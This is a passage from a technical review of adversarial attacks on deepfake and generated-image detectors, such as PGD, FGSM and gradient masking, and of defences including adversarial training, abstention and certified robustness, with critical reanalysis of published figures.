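These plots are weak evidence because they show the gradient after the attack. The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero when the detector is confidently right and usually much larger when it is confidently wrong, so an attack that fools the detector on more images produces larger gradients regardless of why it succeeded. The plots also can't distinguish tiny gradients from gradients of exactly zero, which matters because these attacks use only the gradient's sign.

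The random start also raised the momentum attack's average transfer success across seven detectors other than CNNSpot from 40.4% to 58.6%. The altered images became more effective at fooling detectors, but the attack had not necessarily found a better gradient.

Noise alone may account for part of the gain. A random start within 8 gray levels adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.6 gray levels, and some detectors of generated images are very sensitive to noise. Khan and colleagues tested several detectors with noise of about 2.6 to 5.1 gray levels. The F1 score of DCT, a frequency-based detector, fell from 99.2% to 23.9%, and that of UnivConv2B fell from almost 100% to 65.4%.

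A simple control would be to count how many verdicts change after the random start, before any gradient step. If many do, I-FGSM will look even worse, because it will have missed changes that random noise alone can produce.

### Do many detectors mask their gradients?

Diao and colleagues conclude that many detectors rely on gradient masking and that a random start easily gets around it. The table supports this for CNNSpot and MobileNet, at least against I-FGSM. But Diao and colleagues report white-box results for both I-FGSM and PGD on only three of their 17 detectors. On the third, Swin-ViT, the two attacks were almost equally successful, with I-FGSM fooling it on 98.8% of the images and PGD on 99.3%.

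"Rely on" also suggests a defence, and these detectors had none. Their masking was more likely a by-product of very confident outputs.

Even with a random start, PGD missed about a fifth of the ProGAN images that FPBA showed to be vulnerable. FPBA may combine up to 18 gradients at each step, while PGD uses one, so PGD with several restarts might have closed some of the gap. In one transfer test, the random start seems not to have helped. The momentum attack, which has no random start, fooled the detector UnivFD on 24.2% of the images, compared with 11.5% for PGD.

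Repeating I-FGSM on the raw logit, from the same unaltered images, would test the rounding explanation directly.

Other detectors' gradients show no sign of misleading PGD. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) describes PGD attacks on five published image detectors, using both real and fake images and perturbations of up to 8 gray levels. The scores of real and fake images became indistinguishable on UFD, FreqNet and NPR, while FatFormer and C2P-CLIP misclassified nearly every image.

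Serrano and colleagues' PGD attack fooled face detectors almost every time when it had full access to them. When transferred to a detector with a different architecture, PGD's changes worked 89.8% of the time, and 66.7% of the time when the training data differed as well. FPBA transferred less well than PGD overall, so its advantage in Diao and colleagues' tests may not hold for every kind of deepfake.

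### CAMME's figures under attack

Khan and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack CAMME, their detector that combines an image's pixels, caption and frequencies. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.1, or 25.5 gray levels. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, starting from the unaltered image. The test set held 1,700 real images and 1,700 fakes, and they altered only the fakes. The generator GLIDE made the fakes in both the training and test sets.

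They report 96.14% for CAMME under FGSM and 89.01% under PGD, and they label these figures both "F1 score" and "accuracy". The label makes a large difference. F1 combines precision, P, the share of flagged images that are fake, with recall, R, the share of fakes that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If the detector flags no real images, P is 1 and the formula gives R = F1/(2 − F1). For PGD, that is 0.8901/1.1099, or about 80%. So if 89.01% is an F1 score, about one fake in five evaded CAMME, rather than the one in nine that a recall of 89.01% would imply.

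The figures are almost certainly F1 scores. The column for unattacked images matches the F1 scores in Khan and colleagues' detailed results, even for the three baselines whose F1 and accuracy differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 points. CAMME's scores of 89.01% and 96.14% on attacked images cannot be the share of attacked fakes it flagged, because no whole number of fakes out of 1,700 gives either percentage.

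The F1 reading does fit whole numbers. CAMME's precision and recall before the attack imply that it flagged seven real images. If it still flags those seven, then 1,369 detected fakes give an F1 of exactly 89.01% after rounding, and 1,580 give 96.14%. The same calculation also reproduces the nonzero results for two of the baselines, UnivCLIP and DCT:

| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, FGSM | F1, PGD | Fakes still flagged, FGSM | Fakes still flagged, PGD |
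|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMME | 99.65% | 96.14% | 89.01% | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| UnivConv2B | 99.97% | 66.56% | 66.68% | unclear | unclear |
| UnivCLIP | 97.63% | 43.04% | 21.43% | 27.8% | 12.2% |
| DCT | 99.20% | 2.31% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| DE-FAKE | 98.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UnivConv2B is an exception because its F1 under both attacks was almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every image in a balanced set. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5/1.5, or 66.7%. Flagging every fake and all but one of the real images would give 66.68%, which is UnivConv2B's score under PGD.

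After the attack, UnivConv2B probably flagged nearly every image, real and fake. An F1 near 66.7% could also mean that half the fakes stayed flagged with no false alarms, but UnivConv2B had flagged only one real image before the attack, and with one false alarm no number of detected fakes gives 66.56% or 66.68%. Flagging nearly everything would make CAMME's closest competitor useless as a detector. It would also suggest a fault in the test, since the attack was meant to alter only the fakes.

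The corrected figure is still high. Even with a budget this large, the undefended detector flagged four-fifths of the fakes, while PGD completely defeated DE-FAKE and DCT.

### A detector that flags whatever looks unfamiliar

Part of this result may be due to a bias in CAMME towards predicting "fake". Khan and colleagues trained it on GLIDE images and tested it on four sets with fakes from other generators. It detected more than 99% of the fakes in each set, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also labelled between 70% and 99% of the real images as fake. On the GLIDE test set, it mislabelled only 0.4% of the real images.

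After the same training, UnivCLIP tended to make the opposite error, missing 60% to 84% of the fakes from the other generators.

An attacked fake may also look unfamiliar, especially after a change of up to 25.5 gray levels per pixel value. A detector that flags unfamiliar images will do well in a test that attacks only fakes, but an attacker might very easily make it flag a real photograph. Khan and colleagues did not report a framing attack.

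Their noise test gives another reason to try one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 lowered CAMME's average F1 to 91.4%, compared with 96.1% under FGSM. Almost all of that noise lies within the attack's budget of 0.1, and random noise should do far less damage than a change computed from the gradient.

There are two simple explanations. The noise may have made CAMME miss about 16% of the fakes, more than twice as many as FGSM did, which would mean FGSM was following a poor gradient. Or the noise may have made CAMME flag about 19% of the real images as fake, which would fit its bias and make framing look easy. Precision and recall for the noisy images would show which is right.

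### What did the attack on CAMME reach?

Khan and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the caption after altering the pixels. If they used a stored caption, one of CAMME's three inputs stayed fixed throughout the attack. In real use, a detector that writes its own captions would caption the altered image, so the attack could change that input too.

The same question applies to the frequency features, because an evaluation program might store the original image's spectrum or recompute it without passing a gradient back to the pixels. If both the spectrum and the caption stayed fixed, CAMME could have detected most fakes without relying on the altered pixels. In a separate experiment, a version using only caption and frequency features reached F1 scores of 96.6% and 97.5% on fakes from the generators it had trained on.

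The results for two of the baselines count against this explanation. DCT fell to 0% under PGD, so the researchers apparently could pass a gradient through the transform, at least for that detector. DE-FAKE, which also uses a caption, failed completely. Neither result shows how the researchers computed the gradient for CAMME, but both suggest that the attack code worked on similar inputs.

Even if the attack did reach every input, the caption and the logarithms of CAMME's frequency coefficients could still have masked the gradient.

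Khan and colleagues also don't report restarts, a loss on the logits or any attack that works without gradients. PGD did more damage than FGSM, but that doesn't rule out masking. The paper links to code, which should show how the attack handled each input.

### Later results from the same group

*Adaptive Inter-Modality Attention for Enhanced Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection Transferability* (Khan, Tuan and Khalil, 2025) presents a later version of CAMME and reports an attack success rate of 14.7% across seven attacks, four to six times better than other detectors. Using more attacks improves the test, but a single figure for all seven is hard to interpret if it is an average.

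If six of the seven attacks each succeeded on 5% of the fake images, an average of 14.7% would mean that the seventh succeeded on 72.9%, and an attacker would use that one. The attacks may also succeed on different images. Their success rates add up to 102.9%, so in principle every image could be vulnerable to at least one attack, although the overlap is probably large in practice.

The detector *CapsFake* also combines pixels, text and frequencies, and it has high detection rates under FGSM and PGD. These results aren't independent support for CAMME, because the Qatar Computing Research Institute's page *Deepfake Detection and Explainability* lists both detectors as the group's own work.

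Their baselines also behave differently in the two evaluations. In the CapsFake tests, UnivConv2B dropped to 15.3% under FGSM but only to 51.0% under PGD. When FGSM does more damage than PGD, that is one of the warning signs of masking. DCT barely dropped in those tests but collapsed in the CAMME tests. The datasets and settings may explain some of this, but the differences make it hard to attribute either detector's resistance to its design.

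The four researchers behind CAMME also co-wrote a review of the field, *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which describes insufficient evaluation of adversarial robustness as a pervasive limitation. No independent team appears to have published a re-evaluation of CAMME or CapsFake under attack.

### Appearance, motion and depth

*CAM-VFD* (Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a video detector, raises similar questions. It combines features from three pretrained networks: CLIP for appearance, VideoMAE for motion and MiDaS for depth. Cross-attention compares the appearance features with the other two, on the theory that a generated video's appearance, motion and spatial layout often contradict one another.

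They attacked videos from the generator CogVideo with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD. The detector classified 99.74% of them correctly without an attack:

| Attack | Budget in gray levels | Accuracy, appearance branch attacked | Accuracy, all branches attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 4 | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| FGSM | 8 | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PGD | 4 | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| PGD | 8 | 79.4% | 77.7% |

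The results show no obvious sign of gradient masking. Larger budgets do more damage, PGD beats FGSM, and attacking all the branches beats attacking one. The gradient clearly helped the attack somewhat, since random noise with a standard deviation of about 7.7 gray levels left accuracy at 98.0%.

Even so, 77.7% is high for a detector without adversarial training. UFD also uses features from a pretrained CLIP network, but PGD with the same budget of 8 gray levels made its scores for real and fake images indistinguishable. The motion and depth branches may make CAM-VFD genuinely harder to fool, or they may have passed little gradient to the attack.

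The small difference between the last two columns fits the second possibility. Attacking motion and depth as well lowered accuracy under PGD by less than two points at 8 gray levels. Yet those two branches carry a lot of information, since together they classified 95% of videos correctly without any appearance features in another test by Elkhodary and colleagues.

Elkhodary and colleagues don't give the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts or the path of the gradient. For example, the gradient would stop at VideoMAE's image processor if that software converts the frames into ordinary arrays. They also say that attacking the appearance branch leaves VideoMAE and MiDaS unaffected. That is possible only if the evaluator gives the altered frames to CLIP and the original frames to the other two, whereas someone who uploads an altered video changes the input to all three.

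The choice of videos may also make the detector look more robust than it is. Elkhodary and colleagues ran their compression and noise tests on videos from two generators, CogVideo and SVD, but they report attacks only on CogVideo, where the detector is most accurate. On SVD videos, it was right about 90% of the time before any attack. The attack tests also have no baseline. In the CAMME evaluation, other detectors collapsed under the attack, which showed that the attack could work, but the CAM-VFD results include no such evidence.

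### Tests that would decide

For both CAMME and CAM-VFD, an evaluator should recompute every derived view after each step and check that each branch returns a usable gradient. If CAMME's caption branch returns none, the evaluator can supply one with BPDA. The evaluator should then rerun PGD with random restarts and a loss on the logit.

Running Square on CAMME would be especially informative because Square needs no gradient. CAMME still flagged 80.5% of the fakes after PGD, so if Square got more than 19.5% past it with the same budget, PGD must have missed changes that fool the detector. Running PGD with an unlimited budget would be another check.

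If about 80% of the fakes stayed flagged through all these attacks, CAMME's resistance to evasion would be much more credible. The evaluator would then need to attack real photographs, because a detector that flags almost anything unfamiliar could pass all the evasion tests.

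## Which defences keep working when the attack is done properly?

Adversarial training, or training a detector on attacked files, has the best record under proper testing. The strongest result so far for a deepfake detector comes from Tau-Anchor, which still flags about two-thirds of political fakes after an attack of 2 gray levels. However, it analyzes only the picture, and it misses most fakes after a PGD attack of 16 gray levels. Nobody appears to have shown comparable robustness in a detector that analyzes picture and sound together.

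### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training files. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after the worst permitted change to each file:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the true label of the file x. For a video with sound, the inner maximum covers a change to the picture and a change to the sound, each within its own budget.

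Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. With the weights fixed, PGD searches for a harmful δ. The training program then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. If δ is the single worst change, the gradient of the loss at that point is also the gradient of the inner maximum, so the adjustment is correct. If the search stops short, training lowers the loss at the wrong point and may not lower it at a worse one.

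Making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8 gray levels rose from 3.5% to 45.8%.

### How training on single steps can backfire

Training with PGD is slow. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network using FGSM, which is faster, for the inner search. That network classified 95.1% of the photographs correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 90.3%, lower than under FGSM.

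A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss so that FGSM lands somewhere harmless. Suppose t is the share of the budget that an attacker spends in the FGSM direction, and a detector gives a fake the score

s = 1 − 6t(1 − t),

flagging it when s is positive. At t = 0 the score falls steeply as t grows, so FGSM spends the whole budget. But at t = 1 the score is back at 1, and training finds nothing to correct. Halfway there, at t = 0.5, the score is −0.5 and the fake passes as real. PGD with steps of 0.25 would find that point after two steps. The training itself has produced gradient masking, without any rounding or other broken operation.

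Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy under PGD can collapse within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. To prevent this, they started each FGSM step at a random point within the budget. The step then ends at a different point each time, so it is harder for the network to become robust only at the points FGSM reaches. After six minutes of training with this change, a CIFAR-10 classifier had 45% accuracy under PGD at 8 gray levels, about the same as with PGD training.

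In *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that the random start does not prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger perturbation budgets. They argued that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller, because the loss is closer to linear over short distances. Their method penalises disagreement between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random nearby point.

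Anyone who trains a detector on single-step attacks therefore needs to test it against multi-step ones. Running PGD on a small batch during training takes little compute and reveals any collapse in robustness as it happens.

### Mixed results on deepfake detectors

Diao and colleagues tried adversarial training on two image detectors, CNNSpot and UnivFD. They used PGD training and TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD:

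| Training images | Detector | Method | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN set | CNNSpot | PGD training | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| ProGAN set | CNNSpot | TRADES | 50.1% | 6.5% |
| ProGAN set | UnivFD | PGD training | 69.6% | 0% |
| ProGAN set | UnivFD | TRADES | 95.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion set | CNNSpot | PGD training | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Stable Diffusion set | CNNSpot | TRADES | 55.2% | 9.4% |
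| Stable Diffusion set | UnivFD | PGD training | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion set | UnivFD | TRADES | 56.8% | 0% |

The 49.9% in the first row is no better than guessing between two equally common classes, though it would be respectable on CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A detector that gives every image the same label scores 50% both before and after an attack, since no change to the pixels affects its output, and CNNSpot seems to have ended up close to that.

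Diao and colleagues report that adversarial training failed to converge, and they conclude that it can't be applied directly to detectors of generated images. They attribute the failure to detectors learning faint, brittle traces of the generator early in training, which stop being useful once the training attack can erase them. That may be right for CNNSpot, but the learning rate, the budget or the starting weights can also make training fail, and other researchers have had more success.

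One of them is a group unconnected with CAMME, despite a shared surname. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, worked with RealForensics, a detector of manipulated face videos that had first learned from genuine talking faces. They trained it on three kinds of face manipulation and tested it on a fourth, rotating through all four. Training used five steps of PGD and testing used ten, with a budget of 8 gray levels. These are the average AUCs under attack:

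| Training | AUC under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% |
| PGD training | 73.5% |
| TRADES | 76.7% |
| Feature similarity learning | 80.8% |

Feature similarity learning, the paper's own method, adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls the features of an attacked clip towards those of the original, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, pushes the features of real and fake clips apart. On unaltered clips, the method lowered the AUC slightly, from 91.5% to 89.7%.

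An AUC near 1% means that the attack had almost perfectly reversed the ranking of real and fake clips, so the gain from training is large. It is less clear how much of that gain would remain under a harder test. Ten steps are few for a 25-frame clip, especially against a network trained on the same kind of attack. The AUC also doesn't show the error rates at any particular threshold.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change it covers. *AVA* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered facial attributes, such as how far a mouth is open, by searching through the inputs of an image generator instead of adding small changes to pixels. Adversarial training had raised one detector's accuracy under PGD to 91%, but its accuracy under this attack was 0%. The two results are consistent, because opening a mouth changes pixels by far more than the few gray levels allowed under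 PGD. The defender chose that limit, and a forger has no reason to stay within it.

### Margin against reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues provide a way to analyse why adversarial training would fail completely on UnivFD but work on a video detector. They compare a clip's margin (its distance from the detector's threshold) with the attack's reach (the farthest any permitted change can move the clip towards that threshold).

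Many detectors turn a clip x into a list of features e(x) and compute the score s(x) = w·e(x) + b, where w holds one weight per feature. For a fake, with threshold τ,

margin: ρ(x) = (s(x) − τ)/‖w‖

reach: r(x, ε) = the largest value of w·(e(x) − e(x′))/‖w‖ over all permitted versions x′ of the clip.

The fake stays flagged under every permitted change exactly when its margin ρ(x) is at least as large as the reach r(x, ε). For a real clip, the signs are reversed and the margin must be strictly larger than the reach. Dividing by the length of w prevents a detector from improving either number just by multiplying its scores by 100.

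In the tests, the reach grew almost in proportion to the budget. For detectors built on a robust encoder, it was 3.8 to 4.4 times as large at 4 gray levels as at 1. Dividing a clip's margin by its reach at 1 gray level therefore estimates its break budget, the budget at which the verdict flips. On CivicBench, this estimate predicted to within 11 percentage points the share of clips whose verdicts an attack of 4 gray levels would reverse.

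The table gives medians for flagged fakes from AIGVDBench, the general benchmark on which the detectors had trained:

| Detector | Margin | Reach at 1 gray level | Break budget in gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on ordinary CLIP | 0.019 | 0.2962 | 0.06 |
| Linear classifier on robust CLIP | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 10.7 |
| Tau-Anchor | 0.268 | 0.0234 | 10.0 |

The first two detectors have nearly the same margin but use different encoders. One uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The other uses Δ-CLIP, a larger, robust version whose pretraining included attacked images, which cuts the attack's reach by a factor of about 130.

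The first row is a video version of UnivFD, which puts a linear classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. If Diao and colleagues also left the encoder frozen, their adversarial training could adjust only w and b. An attack of one gray level could still have moved the features about 15 times the margin, in whatever direction the new w pointed. That would explain why UnivFD scored 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

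The condition is exact, but the measured reach is only a lower bound because it comes from PGD. At 8 gray levels on AIGVDBench, the comparison predicted the outcome correctly for 82.1% of Tau-Anchor's clips, and every error was a clip that was predicted to survive but didn't. If a detector masked its gradients, PGD would underestimate the reach, and the predicted break budget would overstate the detector's robustness.

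### How Tau-Anchor trains

Tau-Anchor starts from Δ-CLIP, and training adjusts only the last four of its 32 layers and the linear classifier. The detector reads 11 frames of a clip, averages their features and scores the average.

At each training step, an attack changes both real and fake clips. It starts at a random point within 4 gray levels and takes one step of 2 gray levels, as in Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy. Because the start is random and the step is short, the attack moves each pixel value an average of 1.75 gray levels in the harmful direction, compared with 4 for FGSM at full budget. That probably lowers the risk of catastrophic overfitting, but checking for it is still necessary.

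The loss includes cross-entropy on the unaltered and attacked clips, plus a penalty for moving the features far from those of the original encoder. The new part is a margin term for attacked fakes:

γ · log(1 + e^((κ − ρ)/κ)),

where ρ is the margin after the attack, κ = 0.15 is the target margin and γ = 1 is the weight of the term. To know where the threshold will be, the program scores 256 real training clips every 100 steps and takes the score that 5% of them exceed.

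Cross-entropy alone does not depend on that threshold. Suppose a detector needs a logit threshold of 3 to keep false alarms at 5%, and an attack lowers a fake's logit to 2.9. The fake now passes as real. But its logit is still well above 0, the boundary implicit in cross-entropy, so the derivative of the loss has a size of only about 0.05 and training barely corrects the error. The margin term penalises the detector until the attacked fake's logit is well above the actual threshold.

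### What Tau-Anchor achieved

Cakiroglu and colleagues again set each threshold for 5% false alarms on unaltered CivicBench clips. The table includes two versions of a method by Mavali and colleagues, which puts a linear classifier on an encoder that has had adversarial training:

| Detector | AUC, no attack | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged, evasion at 2 gray levels | Fakes flagged, evasion at 4 gray levels | Real clips flagged, framing at 2 gray levels | Real clips flagged, framing at 4 gray levels |
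|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on ordinary CLIP | 0.781 | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mavali and colleagues, smaller robust CLIP | 0.774 | 39.4% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Mavali and colleagues, Δ-CLIP | 0.638 | 18.2% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 77.9% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

With a budget of 2 gray levels, no other published detector in the comparison still flagged more than 28.9% of the fakes. Tau-Anchor's false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14% under framing at that budget. The rate started above 5% because the attacked sample contained an unusually large share of legislative footage, which Tau-Anchor tends to flag.

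Mavali and colleagues' method on Δ-CLIP resists framing better than Tau-Anchor, but a detector that flags very little is hard to frame, and this one misses more than four-fifths of fakes even without an attack.

Most of Tau-Anchor's robustness at 2 gray levels comes from the encoder. As a control, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the training attack or the margin term, then attacked 104 fakes that both versions had flagged. At 2 gray levels, the evasion rate was only 8.7 percentage points higher against the control than against Tau-Anchor. At 4 gray levels, 33.3% of the fakes evaded the control and 15.1% evaded Tau-Anchor. Training on attacks caused no visible loss of ordinary accuracy in this case, as Tau-Anchor's AUC on unaltered clips was 0.941, compared with 0.914 for the control.

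The margin term mainly helps the fakes closest to the threshold. It raised the 10th percentile of the fakes' break budgets from 1.9 to 3.0 gray levels but barely changed the median. Ordinary adversarial training on the same encoder did about as well as Tau-Anchor at 1 and 2 gray levels, but lost 10.6 percentage points more of the fakes at 4. The two methods were about equal on both general benchmarks at every budget.

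Trying to protect real clips in the same way failed. The researchers added a margin term for real clips, after deciding what would count as an improvement. At 4 gray levels, the new version flagged 24.3% of attacked real clips as fake, compared with 22.2% for the original, and 29.3% of attacked fakes evaded it, compared with 20.1%.

### Was the attack on Tau-Anchor strong enough?

The main attack ran 100 steps of PGD through the whole detector, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. It followed the gradient of the score itself, which avoids the saturation that can make a cross-entropy gradient vanish. Tau-Anchor scores clips deterministically, so EOT would add nothing, and ordinary backpropagation gives exact gradients.

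They also checked for masking, because single-step training can cause it:

- Auto-PGD with five restarts reversed one verdict that PGD had missed, out of 196 attacked fakes.
- Square, with 1,000 queries, found nothing new on 20 fakes and 20 real clips.
- On the general benchmarks, PGD with 1,000 steps found no new evasions at 4 gray levels and two among 39 clips at 8.
- With larger budgets, the attack kept getting stronger. On AIGVDBench, PGD evaded detection with 97% of the attacked fakes at 16 gray levels and with all of them at 32. On GenVidBench the figures were 82% and 98%.

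Many-step PGD exposes catastrophic overfitting, so a network with that problem should have failed the first of these checks or the main attack itself. Square is the only one of the four checks that would work without a useful gradient, and 20 clips per direction is a small sample. If Square could fool Tau-Anchor on 5% of the fakes that PGD misses, a test on 20 of those fakes would find none of these cases about 36% of the time.

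Tau-Anchor averages the features of 11 frames, so another test was to change only a few frames heavily, in case that worked better. PGD on the three frames with the largest gradients succeeded on only 8% of the AIGVDBench fakes, even at 32 gray levels, because averaging dilutes a change to a few frames.

Together, these tests are much better than those most detectors have had, but Tau-Anchor's designers ran them, and the 66.8% is an upper bound. No independent group appears to have attacked Tau-Anchor yet.

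### Where Tau-Anchor's protection runs out

On AIGVDBench, the share of fakes that Tau-Anchor still flags falls from 88.3% when the attack can change each pixel by up to 4 gray levels to 47.3% when the limit is 8. Many image evaluations use 8 as their standard limit, so their results aren't comparable with the CivicBench figures, which use 2 and 4. Changes of 4 gray levels are already hard to see, but an attacker who accepts faint visible noise can make larger ones.

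The choice of training videos matters at least as much. After training on GenVidBench, whose fake clips come from generators released in 2023, the same method reached an AUC of only 0.791 on CivicBench and flagged 29.9% of the fakes before any attack. On a collection that includes videos from recent commercial generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, it also flagged only 38.0% of the fakes without an attack and 30.4% after an attack of 2 gray levels. Ordinary adversarial training on the same encoder still flagged 35.1% after the attack, but the difference was not statistically significant on the fakes used to attack both detectors.

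The weakness arises partly because the flagged fakes in that collection had a median margin only a third as large as those in the training benchmark, so a smaller change was enough to hide them. Better detection of fakes from new generators would therefore also improve robustness, even if the encoder stayed the same.

Tau-Anchor has no sound branch either, so it can't detect a genuine video with a cloned voice. Its results also don't show whether a second input would make such a detector easier or harder to fool.

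### Adversarial training with picture and sound

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* also describes a defence, for event-recognition models like those it attacked.

The main obstacle to training on video with sound is the computation needed to attack every frame. The method divides each clip into segments, randomly picks some frames and some of the sound in each, and computes one change for the picture and one for the sound to apply to the entire segment. Training also goes through cycles of increasing difficulty. Each cycle starts with few attack steps and few samples, then increases both while switching off a growing share of the units in the fusion layer.

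Under a white-box attack, methods that trained on attacked clips did 10.9 percentage points better than methods that didn't. The new method beat the runner-up by an average of 2.28 points across eight models, and by about 2.2 points on a second dataset of music videos.

It is hard to attribute that lead to the training schedule. The researchers tested the models with their own attack, which combined two loss terms. Their method had trained on the same terms, while ordinary adversarial training had used PGD. A fairer comparison would use several attacks that none of the models had trained on. The gains are also reported without accuracy figures for unaltered clips, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the defence loses on them.

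Applying this training to a lip-speech detector would need care. One term in the training attack makes the picture and sound features less similar, and the model learns to give the same answer anyway. That is harmless for event recognition, but a deepfake detector may rely on this mismatch to recognise a fake. Training it to ignore small mismatches could make it miss subtle forgeries, though nobody seems to have measured this.

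### Declining to give a verdict

A detector can also limit the damage from an attack by giving no verdict when the evidence is weak. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) proposes a method that certifies some images as authentic and labels the rest "plausibly deniable", meaning that someone could credibly claim a generator had made them.

The method works backwards from an image to an input for an image generator, produces a copy from that input, and compares the copy with the original using four measures of similarity, from individual pixels to overall content. If the copy is poor, the image gets a high authenticity score. The researchers set one threshold that only 1% of generated images exceed, and a higher one that only 1% of generated images exceed when under attack. With Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator, the thresholds were 0.0365 and 0.038.

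They attacked their own method with PGD, changing generated images by up to 8 gray levels to raise the authenticity score and using a differentiable approximation of the copying step. The scores of real and generated images overlapped somewhat more after the attack but remained largely separate. In another test, an attacker generated 100 images from one prompt, kept the one with the highest score and ran PGD on it. The score rose from 0.0148 to 0.0154, less than half of what it needed.

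These tests leave considerable room for doubt. The second used only one prompt. Both relied on a gradient through an approximation of a long computation, a common source of masking. PGD's small gain could therefore mean either that the method is robust or that the gradient was poor. An attack that uses only the authenticity score would help to distinguish the two. Also, the higher threshold guarantees a 1% error rate only against the attack used to set it.

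The drawback is that few images pass. Of about 3,000 images from Reddit, only 55 to 79 (roughly 2% to 3%) passed the thresholds set for the four newer generators, while 1,116 passed the threshold for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. A newspaper could use such a method to confirm an occasional photograph, but it would get no answer for nearly all of them. Someone who wants to disown genuine footage might even use the label "plausibly deniable" to support their claim.

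Before the attack, the five ordinary detectors that PGD defeated in the same work were only 37% to 52% accurate on images from generators they hadn't trained on, so their collapse adds little evidence. The accuracy of a sixth, D3, fell from 83.9% to 1.75%.

### Certified defences

Unlike testing with attacks, a certificate would rule out every successful attack within the perturbation budget. But the available certification methods are poorly suited to deepfake detection.

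Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common verdict over many noisy copies of a file, is the method that scales best to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the verdict can't change as long as the total length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, stays below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 99% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33.

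Even a small limit on the change to each pixel value allows a large total change. In a colour image of 320 by 320 pixels, changing all 307,200 values by one gray level gives a total change of length √307,200/255, or about 2.17 on the 0 to 1 scale. To certify that with 99% agreement, σ has to be about 0.93, which is 238 gray levels. Noise that strong would hide the image. Some detectors of generated images fail with noise of only 3 to 5 gray levels, because the traces they rely on are faint.

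Bounding the features instead of the pixels has a different problem, which is that it understates how robust the detector is. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that an attack on Tau-Anchor and similar detectors moves the features 6 to 7 times as far in total as it moves them towards the threshold. A certificate that limits only the total movement has to assume that all of it is towards the threshold. If a fake actually needed a change of 10 gray levels to evade the detector, the certificate would guarantee detection only up to about 1.5, even if the total movement were calculated exactly.

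Among defences for models with several inputs, the runner-up in the audio-visual comparison has some theoretical support. *Quantifying and enhancing multi-modal robustness with modality preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the size of the change needed to fool a model that combines two inputs. The bound is larger when each input separates the classes clearly by itself, and the paper's training method tries to increase the bound. But the audio-visual comparison measured how often an attack succeeded against the trained models, so its figures, like other attack results, are upper bounds on robustness.

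*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides certificates for multimodal models, including one that recognises emotions from video and sound. It runs the model on many small random samples of each input and takes a vote. If an attacker alters 5 of 300 frames and each sample contains 10 frames, about 84% of the samples contain no altered frame, so the attacker can influence only the remaining 16% of the votes.

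This guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of parts of the input, though each of those parts can change by any amount. It would help against a forger who replaces a few frames or a short stretch of speech. PGD with a budget of one gray level can alter all 300 frames, so none of the votes would come from a clean sample.
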